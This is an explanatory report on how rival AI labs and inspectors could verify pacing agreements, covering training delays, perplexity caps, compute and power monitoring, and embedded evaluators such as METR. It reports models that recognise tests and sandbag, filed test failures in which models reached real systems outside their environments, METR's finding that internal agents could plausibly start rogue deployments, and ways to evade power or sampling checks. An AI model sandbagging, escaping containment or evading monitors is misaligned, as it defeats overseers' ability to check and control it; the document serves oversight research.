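Rivals would find it almost impossible to confirm that Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The length of the delay is also unclear, since November to January could mean anything from about one month to three. Outsiders couldn't confirm the reason either. Anthropic expected the last of its SpaceX capacity in December, and a company waiting for chips would also start in January. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, but a suspicious rival would consider it.

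At about the same time, Anthropic took another step that rivals can partly check. It paused the general release of some new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Rivals would notice if Anthropic released one of the paused models, but they could not see from outside whether it had broken its commitment on internal deployment.

The 14-day wait is harder to check than either. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and Anthropic decides which models count and when training is over. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, so Anthropic also decides which research is covered. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge the line between safety work and capability work, but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. Anthropic held Mythos back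 for at least eight times as long as this wait.

The short wait does make cheating less worthwhile. Suppose a lab takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, and all of that work depends on the newest model. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep using older models during the wait. If the gain from cheating grows with the number of days skipped, breaking the longer wait gains a lab four to six times as much. In the repeated game described earlier, the required chance of detection rises in proportion to that gain. If a 2% chance of detection is enough to sustain a 14-day wait, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would need a chance of roughly 9% to 13%. However, a longer wait also gives an inspector more time to find a breach before it is over.

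### The share prospectus as a partial check

Five weeks before the essay, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The prospectus was filed on 26 October as part of a Form S-1, where a false statement could be expensive. Tech Trenches quotes the length given there, "for more than a month", and takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced in November. If so, Anthropic put the delay on record before the original start month began, so it can't have simply missed its date and called the result a precaution afterwards.

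Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a false statement of an important fact in such a filing without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic but accepts this argument and concludes that the company probably did move something. The legal risk also seems to lead companies to disclose facts they would otherwise keep quiet. NDTV reports that the filing revealed previously undisclosed test failures, in which four models reached real computer systems outside their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

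Securities law, though, has large gaps as a way of policing rivals. It protects investors who lose money, so a competitor that slowed down because it trusted the filing would have no claim unless it had also bought shares. A statement only has to be true when the filing takes effect, so a company that honestly planned a delay and later dropped the plan wouldn't have made a false statement. Much of the risk section also concerns things that might happen, and such statements are very hard to prove false. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites one example, a warning that new models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

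The check also doesn't apply equally to all labs. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, Yeni Şafak reports. Google and Meta are already listed, but they are so large that they might not have to tell investors about one postponed training run.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that labs limit a measurable property of their models instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, researchers take a text that was not in its training data and look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

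log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

A lower score means better prediction, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. The table shows the scores OpenAI published. The middle column converts each score into the average probability the model gave to the correct token. This average is a geometric mean, and the conversion assumes the scores use natural logarithms.

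| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score, alongside other measurements, that none of them will exceed until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out.

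On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this proposal part of a broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also describe the verification problem from a lab's point of view, writing that OpenAI makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

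A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on chips because it would also account for more efficient training methods, which let a lab build a better model with the same hardware. A METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, made this argument in a comment that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, and the most serious one for an agreement between rivals is that labs' scores are hard to compare. Labs use different test texts and training data. They also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models have the same total error of 760 on the same passage. The score is the error per token, so a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76, while one that splits it into 800 scores 0.95. Labs could remove this difference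 by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need to agree on a test text. OpenAI's scores come from a snapshot of its own code, and no other lab has published comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Perplexity also misses gains made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A cap set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a cap might restrict more now, but labs that reached it could shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

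The remaining two weaknesses concern what a given score means. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, so nobody can say in advance which dangerous ability will appear at 0.70. Text is also partly unpredictable, so no model can score below some unknown floor. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in ability. Small measurement errors would then matter more. The difference in tokens in the example above already changes the score by three times as much as the step from 0.76 to 0.70.

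Even a perfect metric would leave open the question of who measures it. The perplexity score describes the model after pretraining, and developers of closed models generally don't let outsiders use that version. Labs normally want a low score, but under a cap they would want to report a higher one, which they could do by testing an earlier version of the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

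Publishing scores could also make the race worse. Pachocki admits that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that kind of knowledge raised the danger. An outsider who reported only whether each lab was under the cap would avoid this problem, but the labs would then need outside help to police each other.

### What rivals could police without help

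Labs could hold one another to a limit on model releases using only public evidence, because a breach would be obvious on the day it happened and hard to excuse. They could also check that a rival had published a promised policy or report, and test whether its public models refused the requests they were supposed to refuse. A cap on very large new data centres might also work, if the labs could agree on how to count rented capacity.

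Labs couldn't check how thoroughly a rival had tested a model, or enforce any of the development limits: a delay to pretraining, a cap on reinforcement learning, or a wait before using a new model for research.

If labs agreed only to commitments their rivals could observe, they would restrict the release of models but not their development. That would protect the public from some misuse. But each lab could keep building stronger models and using them internally, and neither customers nor competitors could test those models while the limit held.

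## Checking compute and training runs

The work that rivals can't observe from outside happens on chips, which occupy buildings, draw power, exchange data and produce results that others can recompute. Researchers in compute verification try to turn these physical traces into evidence of what a data centre has been doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification systems, gives examples of what a lab might want to prove. One is that its chips ran only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A lab that had agreed to pause training would want to prove this without showing a competitor its model, its data or its customers' messages.

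*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a plan that much later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a 2022 DeepMind language model.) Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run had produced the saved weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

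*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expanded this into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and shows how much they overlap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) also includes inspectors, a chip registry and monitoring both on and off the chip. The comparison doesn't list re-running declared work as part of Harack and colleagues' proposal, although it is central to Baker and colleagues' plan.

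### From a declaration to a verdict

Suppose a lab declares that it used its 10,000 chips only to serve users this month. The lab first gives inspectors a list of the chips' serial numbers and locations, and the inspectors visit to check it against the machines.

The lab then hands over a record of what each group of chips did, hour by hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for adding up such records:

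compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second (roughly an Nvidia H100) and run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10^25 operations in total. An American executive order for a time required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The chips' total doesn't show whether they were training a model or running one for users.

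So the inspectors check samples. If a segment is one hour of work by a group of 100 chips, the month has 72,000 segments. The lab first submits a hash of each segment's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The inspectors draw 100 segments at random only after they have the hashes, because a lab that knew the sample in advance could make sure those segments were clean.

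A facility that both sides trust then re-runs the sampled segments. To check serving, it loads the declared model, feeds it the same requests and compares the answers with the recorded ones. To check a permitted training run, it would start from one set of saved weights, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next saved set. The sampled segments make up only 0.14% of the lab's work, and a facility with 100 chips would finish re-running them in about four days.

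Inspectors can't require a perfect match when they compare results. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word in the answer. Inspectors therefore have to set a tolerance, and they risk accepting false records if it is too wide or accusing honest labs if it is too narrow.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages when a segment doesn't match, which is much more forgiving than a grim trigger. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks on that part of the system, ask the lab to pause a cluster, and finally impose partial penalties.

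### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments breaks the rule and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 2% of segments in breach and 100 checks, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Share of segments in breach | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
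| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the data centre, as long as there are many more segments than checks. Inspectors could cover a site ten times as large with the same 100 checks.

These chances are high compared with the 7% to 31% a month needed in the repeated game wherever detection could deter cheating at all. If 2% of segments were in breach, 19 checks a month would give a 31% chance of detecting a breach. Using only 2% of its compute, this lab would need about 40 years to accumulate 10^26 operations. To finish a secret training run of that size sooner, it would have to use far more of the chips' time, which would make the run easier to find.

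The 87% chance of detection assumes that re-running a bad segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed only 80% of bad segments, the chance of detection would fall to 80%. Honest segments can also fail to match by accident. If 0.5% did, an honest lab would face at least one mismatch in 39% of months, so inspectors would need a reliable second test before accusing anyone.

Undeclared chips lower the chance of detection much more, because inspectors can only sample from the record they have. If the lab moved half of its forbidden work to chips that weren't on the inventory, the share in breach on the declared chips would fall to about 1%, and 100 checks would have a 63% chance of finding a breach. If the lab moved all of it, the chance would be zero, however many segments the inspectors checked. Baker and colleagues conclude more generally that a system of checks is about as good as its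 weakest part, since a cheat will choose the part where it is least likely to be caught.

### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry is meant to ensure that labs have no undeclared chips. It needs no new science, and it reveals only how many chips a lab has and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it workable for new chips because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building.

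Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 300,000 chips would fill thirty data centres the size of the one in the example. Satellites reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

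Cloud companies' records offer another way to check a lab that rents its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to the US government or to accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence. This is cheap, and a lab would need its supplier's help to falsify the records. But a breach that began just after one report could go unnoticed for six months. In the earlier example, the labs could tolerate that lag only if they were patient and cheating gave no lasting lead. Bills also don't show what the chips were used for. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies can fairly easily track how they divide their compute between uses, and suggest that governments set up systems for reporting this confidentially.

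### Measuring power

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, and inspectors can measure that energy with a meter on a power cable where the lab can't interfere with it. During a large training run, power use rises while the chips calculate together and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Serving a model to users doesn't produce this regular pattern because the mix of requests keeps changing.

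Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power drawn by an entire data centre. In five-minute recordings, their software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise training, only one worked, in an extreme form that hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

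These results come from power readings that the researchers generated with a mathematical model, and nobody has yet published a test of the method on a working data centre. The software identifies training only by its rhythm of power use, so it also flags other work with a similar cycle.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the supply of just one chip, an Nvidia H200, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. His software learned the pattern of permitted work (serving and idling) and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

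If each of 10,000 chips in a data centre produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, as the tested chip did, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals in some way that nobody has tested. The rate is also uncertain, because the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of serving.

Kimpson's most useful finding for inspectors may be how the check fails. It compares a chip's activity with reference recordings of permitted work, which have to come from the lab's own chips. When he left idling out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. When the recordings were inconsistent or contaminated by training, the monitor missed hidden training. In one of these tests it missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording,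 spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. Even then, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. He compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't settle it.

Gargiulo and Kulp, and separately Rahman and Tajdari, earlier trained software on labelled examples of AI training runs and other computing work. Kimpson reports their results, which are shown below with the newer ones.

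| Test | Source of the data | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by a chip | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an added test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips themselves, nine types | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
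| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute recordings | At least 87% of runs over a day |

The rows aren't directly comparable, partly because Kimpson didn't test the disguise that had weakened the earlier methods most, and none of the disguises he did test adapted to his software.

A meter is much worse at showing how much work a chip did. The energy used per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings, all of which the lab controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate the most hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in its declared mode. The ratio can exceed 1 because chips perform simpler arithmetic faster. Under the tightest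 restrictions, with inspectors able to re-run the declared work, the ratio fell to 0.059. For the lab with 10,000 chips, that would still allow as much hidden work as 590 chips could do at full speed.

Power meters are fairly cheap and can be installed in existing buildings. They reveal less information than most methods, but still some. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A lab might therefore not want a competitor to have a detailed recording of its power use, and the inspectors' equipment would need to keep that recording private.

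### Watching the network

Inspectors could attach a network tap at the boundary of the data centre or between the chips. At the boundary, it would record everything that enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists what both sides would need from such a device. It must capture every connection to the outside, and the lab must not be able to send significant amounts of information past it undetected. The inspectors should receive only hashes, and the lab must be able to confirm this. The device must also fit existing sites with about 100,000 chips or more.

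Taking the hashes from a device that both sides trust would make the sampling procedure much stronger, because the lab could no longer leave requests out of its record or invent them. But work that never crosses the boundary, such as a training run whose results stay in the building, would not appear in these hashes.

Taps between the chips would record more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. Baker and colleagues list analyzing this traffic as an unsolved problem, since inspectors would have to show that a cluster ran the claimed work and nothing else. The strongest versions would also require new hardware next to the chips. Taps there would handle some of a lab's most valuable information, so the lab would have to trust them completely.

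Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running another test on racks of H100 servers. In that test, a government-funded team tries to break the system and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo's article gives no accuracy figures for either project, and a rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips at a frontier site.

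### Signed reports from the chips

A chip could also log its own work. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software, which could keep the log. The chip would sign the log with a secret key stored inside it, and inspectors could use the signature to confirm where the log came from and that nobody had changed it.

Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some of the technology is already on sale, including Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. But Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant monitoring software the approach would need doesn't exist yet. Labs might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough, which would be far more expensive than installing meters.

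Everyone would have to trust the chip's maker as well. China would have good reason to doubt reports from American chips about Chinese data centres. The problem is smaller among American labs but remains, because Google designs some of the chips that it rents to Anthropic. If OpenAI relied on reports from those chips, it would be trusting one competitor's hardware to check another.

### Re-running work in a shared facility

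Re-computation gives the most direct evidence that the declared work took place, but it also exposes the most information, because the facility needs the weights, data and code to repeat a training step. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and that can take in a lot of information but release little more than a verdict. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggested in an August 2026 report that a trusted AI system could examine the material, answer a narrow question such as whether the lab broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

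The hardware is affordable for companies of this size. IFP puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the 100 chips in the example would cost several million. Security is harder, and nobody has yet built a shared cluster that rival frontier labs trust with their weights. Baker and colleagues still list such clusters as something researchers need to develop. They also want better tests for data and code designed to make a false record pass.

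Re-running shows that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine re-running with a power meter. Inspectors would calculate how much compute the declared work needed and check whether the measured total left room for undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 0.059 is an estimate of how much room would remain under the tightest conditions.

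Another way to close this gap is to make secret training impractical. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a model in training would lose its progress. It also suggests requiring proof that the chips spend more than 95% of their computation on an approved task. The author's untested guess is that either measure would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around it would take at least a year unless AI sped up the research.

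IFP calls the field immature and says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on it. Most of the promising technologies don't have working prototypes. IFP wants the US government and industry to set up shared test clusters, hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, and build a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify. A good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $3.1 billion a month in Anthropic's SpaceX contracts. Cost therefore doesn't explain why labs have done so little of this research.

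### What compute checks miss

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some of the work that improves models. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference, so on a power meter they may look the same as serving customers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also warns that a company limited to serving customers during a pause could save the records and train on them afterward. The group proposes that companies promise not to do this and not to buy AI-generated data from others. Inspectors would then have to check where a lab's data came from as well as how it used its chips.

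Small experiments would also go unchecked. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid interfering with ordinary research. But labs test many ideas on a small scale first, as Anthropic continued to do during its six-week delay.

Those experiments can also produce better algorithms, which gradually weaken any rule that sets a fixed limit on compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 40,000 chips to train today and better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years it would take 10,000 chips, about the number in the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. After five years it would take 1,250. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, efforts to find hidden capacity fail before other parts of an agreement, because small sites look like ordinary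 buildings and there are far more buildings to search. Checks on registered sites hold up better because inspectors monitor each chip wherever it is, but they have to inspect more companies.

Lowering the limit each year would help for a while, but would also cover more and more legitimate work. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that people can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than permanent prevention, but close to what the labs mean by pacing.

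### Companies in one country and rival states

Most of these methods were designed for governments that expect each other to cheat, and verifying an agreement among five American companies is easier. According to IFP, a government may already be able to enforce limits within its own borders without new technology, because companies fear legal action. Investigators can demand records from a lab and its suppliers and compare the two. Staff can speak to investigators with legal protection, whereas a state breaking a treaty may punish its whistleblowers. A company also has fewer ways to hide a large data centre than a state does.

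The AI Futures Project's domestic plan relies on these advantages. One version would make each company spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the work reported as serving really was. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. To cheat, a lab would have to deceive the auditors, its cloud suppliers and many of its own engineers at once.

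A private agreement would have fewer of these tools. OpenAI can't subpoena Anthropic's records, so the contract would have to give an auditor access to them and set a penalty for refusing. Billing audits, inventories and inspections could begin under such a contract, and the shared facility could come later. Between the United States and China, power meters and network taps matter more, because neither side would trust the other's records or employees. Each would also want its intelligence agencies to search for hidden sites.

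Weak verification technology also limits what an agreement can require. A complete halt is comparatively easy to check, because inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off. If an agreement allows serving and safety research but restricts work on stronger models, inspectors must tell these uses apart. IFP warns that, without better tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". American labs could avoid some of this difficulty by letting auditors read their job records, but the auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects that to be very difficult, since most research mixes safety and capabilities work. It suggests making companies publish nearly everything they produce with their safety compute, so that any lab using it for a secret advance would have to reveal the advance to its competitors.

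## Checking safeguards and conduct from inside a company

Inspectors can express a lab's total compute as a single number, and when they re-run an hour of its work, the result either matches or doesn't. Safeguards have no comparable measure, because misuse filters, sandboxes, monitoring and weight security all fail in different ways, and a company that is excellent at three of them can still have a serious failure in the fourth. If rivals promise each other "adequate" safeguards, someone has to decide what is adequate, and that person needs access to much more of the company than its chips.

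### Why a clean test proves so little

Suppose an evaluator attacks a misuse filter 300 times and every attack fails. If those attacks were a random sample of the ones the filter will face in use, the evaluator could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of attacks get through (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of tests). A 1% rate would still let through 100 of every 10,000 attacks. Real attackers also don't work at random. They try new approaches until one works, then share it. One successful attack is enough to prove that the filter has a fault, which no number of failed attacks can rule out.

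The evaluator is more likely to miss misbehaviour if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it takes all 300 test tasks to be real, the chance that the evaluator sees no misbehaviour is about one in five million. If it recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 30 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none rises to 21%. METR maintains a dataset of examples of models behaving in ways that spoil tests, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers prompted some of these examples, but others arose naturally.

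The most concrete measurements of containment come from its failures, such as the nearly ten weeks OpenAI took to trace its agents. A rival can't use such a figure to judge how good the repaired safeguards are.

Evaluators can also test a company's internal safeguards by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. METR did this to Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and published the results in March 2026. But the attackers' success rate depends on their skill and time as well as on the safeguard, so two labs' rates would be comparable only if equally good teams attacked both under the same rules.

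### What an embedded evaluator can see and publish

Outside reviewers mostly see what a company gives them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An embedded evaluator is supposed to be able to look beyond what the company provides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes Amodei's September promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for outsiders who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Someone with that access could find out how long a safety test took, who read the monitoring alerts, and what changed after a bad result.

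Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms with METR.

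Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

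Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The table compares the tiers with what OpenAI told Reuters.

| Arrangement | Access | Can the evaluator publish without approval? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
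| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | No | Anthropic approves the text |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | Yes | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Yes | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI's stated position | Both sides settle the scope before testing | OpenAI says it isn't seeking approval over the full text | OpenAI removes confidential information, and the evaluator can disclose major redactions |

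METR's terms come close to the September promise on publication but fall further short on access. How much the limits on access matter depends on what the evaluator is checking. Without knowing a model's architecture, an evaluator can probably judge whether staff respond to monitoring alerts, but would find it harder to judge whether a training run broke a limit on new designs.

thezvi complained that the labs were "not giving us the full promise of employee-like access", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He still thought it was good that they were letting evaluators in. The companies' answer is that some secrecy is necessary. They told Reuters that they need to protect confidential information, and that Anthropic wants to approve reports from new evaluators until the two sides know each other. The difficulty, as a person with knowledge of past dealings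 told Reuters, is that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside investigators can depend on the company being investigated. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

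### What follows a bad finding

Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high. Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

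In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the equivalent part of the August report. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In both cases METR's sanction was publicity. Nothing in the terms CNA describes lets METR stop a training run or fine anyone. Publicity may be enough to embarrass a company about to sell shares. But a safety agreement would attach duties to thresholds, and a lab that had to pause after crossing one would have good reason to dispute the word "plausible". The labs would need to decide beforehand who settles such a dispute and whether the work continues in the meantime.

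### METR's pilot at four companies

The closest thing so far to a common inspection ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose in the public report.

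METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

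The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, a change METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so a reader who sees four names can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. In a safety agreement, this option would be most useful to the lab with the most to hide, so the other labs would have to treat a withdrawal as informative, and probably as a bad sign.

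Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the pilot's design and some of its own decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable in a pilot that depends on voluntary participation, but a lab deciding whether to keep to an agreement wants to know which company isn't complying.

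### Measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

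METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also looked at training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain.

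Inside access raised the estimate, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

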